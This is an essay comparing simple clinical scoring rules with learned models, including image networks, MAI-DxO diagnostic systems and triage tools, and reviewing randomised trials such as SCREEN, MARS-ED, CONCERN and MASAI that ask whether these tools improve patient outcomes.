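The new score is less convenient than the old one because its weights are decimals (needing help to move counts 4.3 points). But it is still easy to read, and a reader will soon notice that a fall in the six months before admission, which used to score 5 points, now scores 0. The likely reason is that the algorithm learned to predict which patients received intensive preventive care. The researchers labelled patients by their care because falls are rare and preventive care hides some of the risk. Most patients labelled high-risk had at least six intensive precautions, such as bed alarms or extra rounds, in each three-day window for half their stay. Low-risk patients had at most one. The AUROCs therefore measure how well each tool identifies the patients nurses chose to protect. They also leave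 out most of the roughly 13,000 patients in between, who would have been the hardest to classify.

Ganjkhanloo and colleagues report how the scores classified the 498 admissions in which a patient fell. At the lower cut-off, the old and new scores each flagged 460 of them, with nearly equal numbers of false alarms. At the higher cut-off, the new score flagged 249 instead of 183, but it also flagged 12,922 patients who did not fall, up from 7,115. The share of flagged patients who fell dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%. Precautions may have prevented some falls among the flagged patients, so these counts do not prove that the new weights are worse. They do show that a gain of 0.05 in AUROC on a stand-in outcome can nearly disappear on the real one. The study gives no such counts for XGBoost, so it is unclear whether its further lead of 0.03 means it would predict more falls.

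## The case for learned models

The case for learned models begins with images and signals, which Rudin's argument doesn't cover. Much of what a doctor needs to know is in a scan, a heart tracing or a slide of tissue, and a scoring rule can use it only after someone has reduced it to a few numbers or yes-or-no answers. If the reduction discards something that predicts the outcome, the rule underfits, and some patients miss treatment they need while others get treatment they don't. The loss of information should be greater for images and signals than for vital signs and laboratory values, which are already recorded as numbers.

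### Form, inputs and target

A simple rule can underfit because of its form (the points and cut-offs), its inputs or its target. CAPRA-S, a score that predicts whether prostate cancer will return after surgery, gives 1 point for a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) between 6.01 and 10 and 2 points for a level just above 10, so it scores 6.1 and 10.0 the same but 10.0 and 10.1 differently. Adding up points also assumes that a finding means the same thing in every patient. Where it doesn't, as with the oxygen levels that led to the second scale in NEWS2, a committee has to notice the exception and write it in. A boosted-tree model or a network can learn such exceptions from data, if the data contain enough examples.

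A simple scoring rule uses only the few findings that a person can enter. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts and 100 of them will deteriorate. The best possible formula gives each of them a risk of 10%. Suppose also that a scan would show that half of them have a risk of 2% and the other half a risk of 18%. The 10% estimate is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who treats only patients with a risk of at least 15% would treat nobody and miss all 100. With the scan, the same doctor would treat 500 patients and reach 90 of the 100. Better weights can't produce this gain, because the two halves have identical charts.

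The target is what the developers built the tool to predict. If the target is a doctor's grade, a tool that predicts it perfectly will repeat the doctor's mistakes. Learned models can have this fault too. The new falls score at Johns Hopkins, for instance, reflects the nurses' choices about whom to protect. A developer can fix a bad mathematical form by fitting a more flexible model to the same records, but fixing a bad target or poor inputs requires different data.

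### Knee X-rays and pain

Osteoarthritis of the knee shows how much the target can matter. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and runs from 0 to 4. The radiologist judges the image as a whole rather than adding up points, but the grade, like a points score, reduces a complicated picture to a small number that influences treatment. The grade is only loosely related to pain. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, which had led researchers to look for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

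In 2021, American researchers tested that explanation by training a deep network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, using the X-ray alone. The data came from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and the researchers kept 1,295 for testing. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than the others. Adjusting for the Kellgren–Lawrence grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's prediction also accounted for 32% of the pain gap between income groups, compared with 16% for the grade.

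The network's output is a continuous number, while the grade has only five levels, so the network's advantage might have come from its finer scale. To test this, the researchers cut the output into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, and it still explained pain better than the grade did. The grade and the other standard X-ray features together explained only 73% of the variation in the network's output, so the network had learned more than how to combine features radiologists already record. The network and the radiologists had the same images, but the network was trained to find whatever in them was associated with pain.

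The choice of training patients also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups.

The Kellgren–Lawrence grade is a weak comparator in one respect, because it describes joint damage and was not designed to predict pain. A short formula fitted to pain might have narrowed the gap. The network was also far from accurate for individuals, explaining 16% of the variation in pain against 10% for the grade, and all its test patients came from the same research programme as its training patients. The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network relied on, so a supervisor learns that the standard grade leaves something out but not what to add to it.

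The omission may affect who gets a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with both severe pain and severe damage on the X-ray. When the network's output replaced the grade as the measure of damage, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions, and only a trial could show whether the extra patients would benefit from surgery.

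### Heart tracings and the millimetre criteria

Emergency doctors use a much simpler rule to decide which patients with chest pain need an artery opened immediately. They measure how far one part of the heart tracing, the ST segment, rises above the baseline. The rule requires a rise of at least 1 mm on the paper in two neighbouring leads (views of the heart from different electrodes). For two of the leads on the front of the chest, the threshold is 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men aged 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men.

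The treatment is for a blocked artery, which the ST-elevation criteria detect only indirectly. Some blocked arteries never raise the ST segment enough to meet the criteria, while some harmless conditions do. The criteria also measure only the height of the segment, though the tracing's shape and proportions carry information too. For example, a small rise can be alarming if the rest of the heartbeat is small on the tracing.

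Herman, Meyers and colleagues (2024) trained a deep network on 18,616 tracings to recognise blocked arteries, using the patients' clinical results as the target, and tested it on 2,222 other patients from several countries. The network detected 80.6% of the blocked arteries with a specificity of 93.7%, compared with 32.5% and 97.7% for the millimetre criteria. If one patient in five has a blocked artery, then out of 1,000 patients the criteria would detect 65 of the 200 cases and raise about 18 false alarms, while the network would detect 161 and raise about 50. The 96 extra detections would be worth the 32 extra false alarms, because patients whose blocked arteries are missed are losing heart muscle.

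Specialists who read the same tracings by eye found 73% of the cases with a specificity of 95.7%. Since skilled people can get much of the same information from the tracing, most of the network's lead over the criteria comes from how poorly the criteria summarize it. But a small hospital seldom has such a specialist available at night, so it uses the millimetre criteria instead.

An American registry study published in 2025 tested the network in patients for whom hospital staff had already called the emergency team. Of 601 confirmed heart attacks that needed immediate treatment, the network identified 553 from the first tracing, while standard triage had identified 427. The false-positive rate was 7.9% for the network and 41.8% for standard triage. These results are retrospective. They also come only from patients already suspected of having such a heart attack, so they give little indication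 of how many false alarms the network would raise among everyone who arrives with chest pain. The company that sells the network helped develop and test it, which makes independent studies more valuable.

### Doctors' own model of heart attack risk

If published criteria are too simple, doctors might make up for it with their own judgement. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), who both also worked on the knee study, examined whether they do in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They used data from 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital to study doctors' decisions about whether to test a patient for a blocked artery. The test could be a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries of the heart.

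They trained a model on 16,405 variables from the patients' records to predict which tests would lead to treatment. A doctor can see how a patient looks and has the heart tracing, which the model lacked, so they did not assume the model was right when it disagreed with a doctor. They used it only to pick out groups where a mistake seemed likely, then checked what had happened to those patients. Doctors are testing a group too much if they almost never find a blockage, and too little if they leave the group untested and many of its members soon have heart trouble.

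Testing low-risk patients and failing to test high-risk ones were both common mistakes. Among tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. About 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life gained. In the highest-risk group of untested patients, 15.6% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, although guidelines recommend considering a test at a risk of 2%.

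Doctors might have had good reasons not to test those patients, such as their being too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked only at patients who had not even had a heart tracing, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among those in the highest-risk group, 4.3% still had an event. The hospital's shifts also provided a natural experiment, since some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others. For patients at high predicted risk, arriving during a high-testing shift reduced deaths over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. Across all patients, it made no detectable difference on average.

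To find out why doctors made these mistakes, Mullainathan and Obermeyer fitted a series of regression models, each limited to a set number of variables. The model that best predicted the test results used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49. The extra information in the larger model helped predict who had a blockage but was unrelated to whom the doctors tested. Of the untested high-risk patients, 74% were in the fifth of patients whose risk the smaller model understated most. The doctors weighted the variables they used fairly well, but they missed many weak clues that together help predict a blockage.

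This is nearly the reverse of Dawes's view that experts choose the right variables but combine them badly. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that the difference may come from modern statistical tools, which can fit complex patterns that older ones could not. Doctors did overrate some obvious clues, such as chest pain. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than patients at the same predicted risk without it. The fast-and-frugal tree from Michigan sends anyone without chest pain or the ST change to an ordinary bed, so a rule like this may build the same bias into hospital policy.

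The study does not show that a scoring rule would do worse than the doctors, because it did not compare one with the model. Even the simpler of its two regressions has seven times as many variables as NEWS2. The study also gives reason for caution about learned models trained on hospital records. The model's predictions implied that testing its high-risk untested patients would find about 2,700 blockages, ten times the number doctors had found in the same data, which the researchers considered implausible. When they added heart tracings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. The doctors had used the tracings to choose whom to test, so a model without them overestimated the risk of the patients left untested.

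### Lung nodules and the Brock calculator

CT scans of smokers often show small spots in the lung, called nodules, but only a few are cancer. The Brock calculator, or PanCan model, estimates the risk that a nodule is cancer from nine items, including the patient's age and sex, the nodule's size and type, and whether it has a spiky edge. McWilliams and colleagues published this short regression formula in 2013. It is a much stronger baseline than the millimetre criteria because its developers fitted it to actual cancers in people having screening scans.

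A deep network can instead take the block of the scan around the nodule as input, so nobody has to decide whether an edge counts as spiky. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) tested such a network on 4,146 people from three European screening trials, with 180 malignant and 7,614 benign nodules. The network was trained on American scans, and neither tool had been developed using data from these European patients. Over the whole screening period, the network had an AUROC of 0.94 and the calculator had 0.93. For cancers found within a year, both had 0.98.

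Those figures show little advantage for the network because most nodules are tiny and plainly harmless, and any tool that uses size will rank them correctly. For nodules between 5 and 15 mm, where doctors are most often unsure, the AUROC over the whole period was 0.90 for the network and 0.86 for the calculator. When the researchers matched each cancer with benign nodules of similar size, the calculator's AUROC fell to 0.60, not far above chance, and the network's fell to 0.79. The calculator gets most of its accuracy from size, and the image contains further information that its other items capture poorly.

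The practical gain would be fewer repeat scans and biopsies. With thresholds low enough to catch every cancer found within a year, the network classed 68.1% of benign cases as low-risk and the calculator 47.4%, so the network raised about 39% fewer false alarms. However, each threshold depends on the one cancer with the lowest score, which the researchers could identify only because they already knew the outcomes. A hospital would have to set its threshold in advance, and a later cancer might score below it.

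### Prostate tissue and CAPRA-S

CAPRA-S gives a total from 0 to 12 based on six findings: the PSA level before surgery, the Gleason grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks), and four yes-or-no items on how far the cancer had spread and whether any reached the edge of the removed tissue. Pathologists often disagree about the Gleason grade, which also reduces a varied tumour to a few categories. In *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict directly from the tissue slides when a patient's PSA would rise again, which is usually the first sign that the cancer has returned.

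Grisi and colleagues trained their network on 806 patients, 508 from a hospital in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and 298 from a largely American collection, and tested it on four other groups. They built four versions, and the table shows results for the one that did best on average when combined with CAPRA-S. The results are given as the concordance index, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur at different times. It is the chance that, of two patients, the one whose cancer returned sooner had the higher score.

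| Test patients | CAPRA-S alone | Network alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijmegen, Netherlands (100) | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.788 |
| United States (723) | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.779 |
| Belo Horizonte, Brazil (421) | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.788 |
| Cologne, Germany (330) | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.749 |

The network alone beat CAPRA-S only at the hospital that supplied most of its training patients, and none of the other three versions beat CAPRA-S elsewhere. A hospital in Brazil that replaced CAPRA-S with the network would have ranked its patients noticeably less accurately. The combination did better than CAPRA-S in all four groups, though by only 0.002 in Cologne.

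Even these gains may be slightly too high. Grisi and colleagues fitted the weights of the combination separately in each test group, which gave it an advantage over a formula fixed beforehand. CAPRA-S was also at a disadvantage because, where records were incomplete, the researchers inferred some of its items from the stage of the cancer. In some groups, they assumed that any advanced-stage tumour had reached the edge of the removed tissue, an item worth 2 points. With complete records, the network might have added less to the score.

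The result still supports the argument about inputs, because the slides contained information about recurrence that the six findings did not. To locate it, Grisi and colleagues removed small squares of the image one at a time and measured how much the predicted risk changed. A pathologist then reviewed groups of the most influential squares. Many showed patterns that pathologists already consider dangerous, but one group that raised the predicted risk showed surrounding tissue with little or no cancer, and CAPRA-S ignores that tissue. If other pathologists can learn to recognise this pattern and it predicts recurrence elsewhere, it could be added to a points score.

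Combining the two tools also helps oversight. The hospital keeps a score that anyone can check, and the network adds one number to it. The doctor can see whether that number changes a decision and by how much, but not why. A supervisor can measure how often the network changes decisions and whether patients do better as a result. If the network stops helping, the hospital can drop it and still use CAPRA-S.

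### Diagnosis without a fixed question

All the tools above are built for a question chosen in advance, such as whether a nodule is cancer. But when a patient arrives with a fever, a rash and weak legs, hundreds of diseases are possible, and the doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order before there is anything to score. No scoring rule exists for that task, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one.

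Microsoft built its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, to diagnose in steps, using general-purpose language models. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system simulates a panel of experts. It first chooses questions about the patient's history and the physical examination, then orders tests and uses the results to revise its list of possible diagnoses, ordering more tests if necessary. Most earlier medical models received all the symptoms, laboratory results and images at once.

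In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The benchmark also recorded every piece of evidence the system requested and estimated the cost of the tests it ordered. A version tuned to save money still scored 81% on the difficult cases.

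In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, the system scored 85.5% and a group of 21 doctors scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the doctors had worked under artificial conditions, without textbooks or colleagues. The new figures partly address this objection. With reference materials, the doctors scored 14 percentage points higher but remained 47 points behind the system. They still worked alone, though, and Microsoft did not test teams of specialists, who would normally handle such cases.

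The cases were also simulations. Each difficult case had an established diagnosis, usually an uncommon one, so these cases can't show how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone with a passing virus. The simulated patients also answered from a written file, while real patients may forget a symptom or describe it badly. The gap was smaller on typical emergency cases, though still large at 33 points, which suggests that the most difficult cases exaggerate the advantage a hospital would see in daily work.

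In another *Science* study, from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI reasoning model real cases from the hospital's emergency department, with the information available at three points between triage and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. This makes it less likely that MAI-DxO's lead comes only from tidy case reports, but the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care.

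A supervisor can in one way follow a system of this kind more easily than a network that reads X-rays, because its list of questions and tests is in plain language. A senior doctor can check the list as they would a trainee's notes and see, for example, that the system never asked about recent travel or that it ordered an invasive test too early. The list doesn't show why the system settled on its diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. EconoTimes reports that the company has not given a start date.

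## The case for judging both by clinical trials

A hospital could also treat a tool like a new drug, regardless of how it works. It would test the tool on patients, preferably in a randomised trial, and adopt it if patients did better with it. It would not adopt a learned model just because it had a high AUROC on old records, or a scoring rule just because it was easy to read.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

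The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of the argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, traces London's case to a similarity between medicine and deep learning. In both fields, people can build something that works long before they understand why it works, and the causal explanations they offer in the meantime are often misleading.

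Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The reasoning was easy to follow, but when American researchers tested two of the drugs in a randomised trial, patients on them died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

Proponents of evidence-based medicine, the dominant school of thought on medical proof, respond to such cases by ranking evidence according to how well it guards against researchers' biases. Expert opinion ranks lowest, followed by case-control studies, which compare the histories of people with and without a disease, and then cohort studies, which follow groups over time. Randomised trials rank highest. In a trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so differences between the groups, such as age or severity, tend to even out, even those nobody thought to record. Laboratory work on mechanisms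 mainly helps researchers interpret what they see in patients.

London therefore thinks it is a double standard to require an explanation of how a model works but not of how a drug works. Liam McCoy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion soon afterwards. They added that clinical judgement is itself hard to explain, since an experienced doctor often can't say what made a patient look ill. They think an explanation is worth having only if it improves performance or trust, and that researchers should put more effort into methods for testing tools that nobody can explain.

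The same standard applies to scoring rules. Anyone can see from the NEWS2 chart why a patient scored 7, but the chart doesn't show whether sending a response team at that score saves lives. The hospital databases behind the score don't show this either, because they record who deteriorated, not what would have happened under a different response.

### Explanations of single predictions

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explaining a single prediction to a doctor gives false reassurance. Suppose a network classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and a heat map marks the lower right lung as the area that most influenced the result. A doctor who sees a shadow there will probably assume that the network responded to the shadow. But the map shows only the area, as Grote also notes, and the network may have responded to something else in it.

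In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of heat map by comparing those from a trained network with those from a network with random weights and from one trained on shuffled labels. The maps often looked much the same. A sensible-looking map is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything sensible. Later researchers found the same problem in medical models.

Rudin makes much the same complaint about added explanations, but she concludes that developers should build models people can read. Ghassemi and her co-authors conclude that developers should validate their models more thoroughly. They still think explanations can help a developer who is looking through many cases for a general fault.

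### How a model differs from a drug

Grote agrees with London that researchers should measure what happens to patients, but he doubts that a trial of software proves as much as a trial of a drug. If a drug works in a representative group of patients, doctors can usually expect it to work in similar patients elsewhere. A model's performance also depends on the scanner, the record system and the way staff fill in forms, so it may change even between hospitals in the same city. Grote cites a network for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

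A points score has less of this problem because its few inputs mean nearly the same thing everywhere. But hospitals may still respond to alerts differently. A trial at a hospital with a critical care team on call all night provides little evidence about how either kind of tool would perform at a hospital without one.

A company may also retrain its model several times in the year after a trial, and each new version is one that nobody has tested in a trial. A tablet sold a year later will still contain the same drug, and a published score stays the same until a committee revises it.

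London and three co-authors responded to problems of this kind in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). They point out that a drug, like a model, helps only when used in a particular way, and that a trial tests the whole package of drug, dose, schedule and patients. For a model, the package includes the task, the alert threshold, the groups of patients it works for, the conditions of use, and a plan for checking that updates or changes in the hospital do not make it worse. This answers the problem of updates well, but it makes a trial result harder to apply elsewhere, because a hospital that buys the same software but assigns nobody to respond to it has not adopted what the trial tested.

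Trials also measure average effects, which can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 4% of patients die under ordinary care. A tool cuts this to 3% for most patients but raises it to 10% for the one in 20 with an unusual condition. Overall deaths fall to 3.35%, and the trial is a success. Researchers can check the small group separately only if they know which group to examine and have enough patients in it. With a readable score, a specialist might have spotted the danger beforehand, as users of the first NEWS did with its oxygen points. Specialists are less likely to spot such a fault in an opaque model, so the hospital may discover it only after patients are harmed.

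Grote also objects that London leaves the doctor little to do except defer to the tool. He prefers networks with some readable parts to both opaque networks and very simple models. His objections are good reasons to do more than run a trial, but they are not a substitute for one.

### SCREEN: a three-item score in Saudi hospitals

SCREEN is the largest trial described here that tested a simple rule. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran it in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. It tested qSOFA, a sepsis score that gives one point each for a breathing rate of at least 22, a systolic pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert. The patient who scored 7 on NEWS2 would score only 1 on qSOFA, for the breathing rate, and would not trigger an alert.

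The hospitals' software calculated the score on every ward throughout the trial, but at first nobody could see the alerts. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the trial's protocol, describes a stepped-wedge design, in which the researchers switched on the alerts on five wards at a time, in random order, until all 45 wards had them. Once a ward had switched over, each alert went to the patient's nurses and doctors, who had to acknowledge it and then assess the patient with a structured form that prompted them to consider blood tests, fluids and antibiotics.

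The table gives the main results for 60,055 patients, as reported by Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials. The ratios compare wards with visible alerts to wards with hidden ones, adjusted for ward and calendar period. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with visible alerts.

| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
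| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney support | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

The adjusted figure implies one death avoided for about every 206 patients screened, but the unadjusted death rates are almost identical. The two results differ because wards switched from hidden to visible alerts over time, so the months with hidden alerts came mostly before the months with visible ones, and the Covid pandemic began in between. Covid was present at admission in 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts and 5.2% of the others. If the later patients were sicker, there could be a real benefit despite equal death rates, and comparing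 wards within the same period is the right way to look for it. But the estimated benefit then depends on how well the statistical model accounts for the pandemic.

The alerts changed what staff did. Among patients whose scores triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. More of them also started antibiotics during their stay, which may explain the extra *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment. The rise in resuscitation calls and kidney support is harder to reconcile with a fall in deaths. SCREEN is encouraging evidence that a three-item score can save lives when a hospital builds a response around it, but a repeat of the trial outside a pandemic would be much more convincing.

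### MARS-ED: an accurate score that doctors did not use

Researchers in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, tested a learned model called RISKINDEX, which predicts death within 31 days from a patient's age, sex and routine blood tests. They randomised 1,303 adults whom internal medicine specialists were treating in the emergency department. Doctors saw the score for 644 of the patients but not for the other 659. They published the results in *Nature Communications* in December 2025.

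According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the model had an AUROC of 0.84. Doctors' ratings of how worried they were, how severe the illness was, and whether a death would surprise them had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.76. NEWS and two longer scores of illness severity, APACHE II and SOFA, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. By this usual measure, the model was clearly the best. But doctors changed the treatment plan for just one of the 644 patients. Admissions and lengths of stay were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

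The equal number of deaths means little on its own, because a trial this small could reliably detect only a fall in deaths of roughly half or more. The single changed plan is more informative, because a score can prevent deaths only by changing care, and the true rate of changes is probably below 1% even allowing for chance.

The timing of the score probably explains much of this result. The protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024), has the doctor complete the assessment and answer questions about the patient's outlook before a researcher shows the score and asks whether the doctor wants to change the plan. By then the doctor has examined the patient, seen the same blood tests and made a decision. Doctors often still learned something from the score, which was higher than they expected for 26.6% of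 patients and lower for 24.6%. But knowing that a patient has a high risk of dying within a month doesn't show a doctor which treatment to add, and for some very ill patients there may be none.

A prediction of death can be useful in other circumstances. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), researchers randomised 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 doctors. A learned model identified patients at high risk of death from their heart tracings and warned the responsible doctor. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of trials, reports that 3.6% of patients in the warning group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one death fewer for every 143 patients. The benefit was mainly among patients the model had classed as high-risk, where an effective warning should help.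 Doctors in that trial received unprompted warnings about particular patients, while doctors in Maastricht saw a number for every patient after making a plan. This may explain the different results, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### MADLAD: choosing who gets the next ambulance

Swedish researchers tested a learned model on a narrower task, helping a dispatcher choose which of several waiting patients with non-urgent calls should get the one free ambulance. In Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on a screen, and the software either marked the one with the highest predicted risk or left that patient unmarked, at random. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and made the final choice.

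The model is a set of boosted trees with 2,367 inputs, mostly words from the call notes and answers to the nurses' standard questions. It predicts four outcomes, including an abnormal first examination by the ambulance crew, and combines the predictions into one risk score. The trial covered 1,245 such choices in two regions between 2021 and 2024.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS2 total, based on vital signs the crew later measured. Ties counted as correct. Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the model and 62.5% without it, or about one more correct choice in every 17. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 choices because one of them had to complete a doctoral thesis.

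A learned model thus improved decisions as judged by a scoring rule. The two tools did not compete, because the model works on what the caller says, while NEWS2 needs a crew with a blood pressure cuff. Because the trial judged decisions by NEWS2, it does not show whether any patient recovered better. The researchers had also chosen the weights of the four predictions partly to make the combined risk behave like NEWS, which may have favoured the model on this measure.

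Spangler and colleagues also had to update their model during the trial. A monitoring committee tracked how closely the model's risks matched patients' later NEWS2 totals. Early on, the match seemed to be getting worse, so the researchers retrained the model on newer data in December 2021. They retrained it again in June 2024, when the second region joined. The result therefore applies to three successive versions of a model that people were monitoring and updating. In McCradden and colleagues' terms, the monitoring was part of the package, so a region that installed one version without monitoring or updating it would be using something the trial did not test.

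### CONCERN: a model of nurses' worry

CONCERN, an American early warning system, uses information that NEWS2 leaves out. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to look in more often and write more notes, even before the vital signs change. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model analyses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments and produces a new risk score every hour. The care team sees the score as green, yellow or red.

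Sarah Rossetti, Kenrick Cato and colleagues tested the CONCERN system in two large health systems and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They used a cluster-randomised design, which assigns whole groups of patients, rather than individuals, to the tool or to usual care. This suits a tool that a whole team sees, because a nurse can't ignore the colours for half the patients on a ward. Liu reported on the medical news site JournalFeed that the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and that the instantaneous risk of death in hospital was 35.6% lower in the CONCERN group. AMIA, the American association for health informatics, adds that stays were more than half a day shorter on average and that the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

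The instantaneous risk of death, which is the chance of dying at a given point in the stay among patients still in hospital, was about a third lower. This is not quite the same as a third fewer deaths, especially as the patients also left sooner. The effect is very large for a coloured indicator on a screen, and a second trial by other researchers might well find a smaller one. Still, the explanation is plausible. Other staff often don't know that a nurse is worried about a patient, or a doctor finds out only when someone decides to call. CONCERN shows the nurse's worry to the whole team, including people with the authority to change the treatment.

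The system's inputs need watching for the same reason. The model relies on nurses' recording habits, not on physical measurements such as blood pressure. If a hospital buys monitors that record vital signs automatically, or cuts paperwork so that nurses write fewer notes, the signal may weaken even if nurses are just as worried. AMIA runs a campaign to reduce the burden of clinical records, and a hospital that follows its advice would have good reason to recheck CONCERN afterwards.

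### MASAI: mammograms with one reader or two

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomised 105,934 women to this double reading or to a system in which a commercial network first scored each image from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that images scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The network also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

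The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the network and 1.76 without it. The uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers with the network to 18% more, although news reports described the result as a 12% reduction. The researchers had set out to show only that the new system was not worse by 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that test.

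Sensitivity was 80.5% with the network and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Together with the interval cancers, these figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with the network and 262 without it, which agrees with the 29% increase that Femtech Insider, a trade site, reports from earlier results. The network group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so were probably cancers that a later screening round would have caught. Some may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. It will take longer to learn whether fewer women die.

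The clearest benefit is to the radiologists, whose reading work fell by 44%. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the network for this benefit alone, since a large loss of safety is unlikely given the trial's results. The trial doesn't support letting the network clear images by itself, because a person still read every image.

### Why accurate prediction need not help patients

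McCradden and colleagues cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials failed to do better than standard care. An example with made-up numbers shows how an accurate tool can have so little effect. Of 10,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate, and a tool flags 80 of them. Staff were already worried about 60 of the 80. They respond to the alert by changing treatment for half of the other 20, and the change saves one in five of those ten patients, so the tool saves two lives. At the same rates, a better tool that flags ten more patients, all of whom staff had missed, saves one more.

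Each of these steps can fail separately. In Maastricht, almost nobody changed the treatment. In the trial of drugs for extra heartbeats, doctors acted on a sign that accurately predicted death, but the drugs they gave to suppress the extra heartbeats were harmful. Most prediction models, simple or learned, likewise identify patients who will do badly rather than patients whom a particular treatment would help.

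False alarms can also cancel the benefit of correct alerts. If every bed in the critical care area is full, a needless escalation may delay care for someone who needs it. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026), a review of 27 studies, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.87 for learned models predicting critical illness in adult emergency patients. Using modelling, it estimates that such tools would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more needless escalations per 10,000 visits. That could be a good trade, but the estimates depend on assumed thresholds and disease rates and were not observed in a hospital.

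Tools that lead directly to an action seem more promising. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, another review, describes a system that flags patients who need a heart tracing within two hours of triage. The system reduced missed tracings and helped staff detect more treatable rhythm problems within 48 hours. Staff who receive the alert know what to do, and the test is cheap and harmless.

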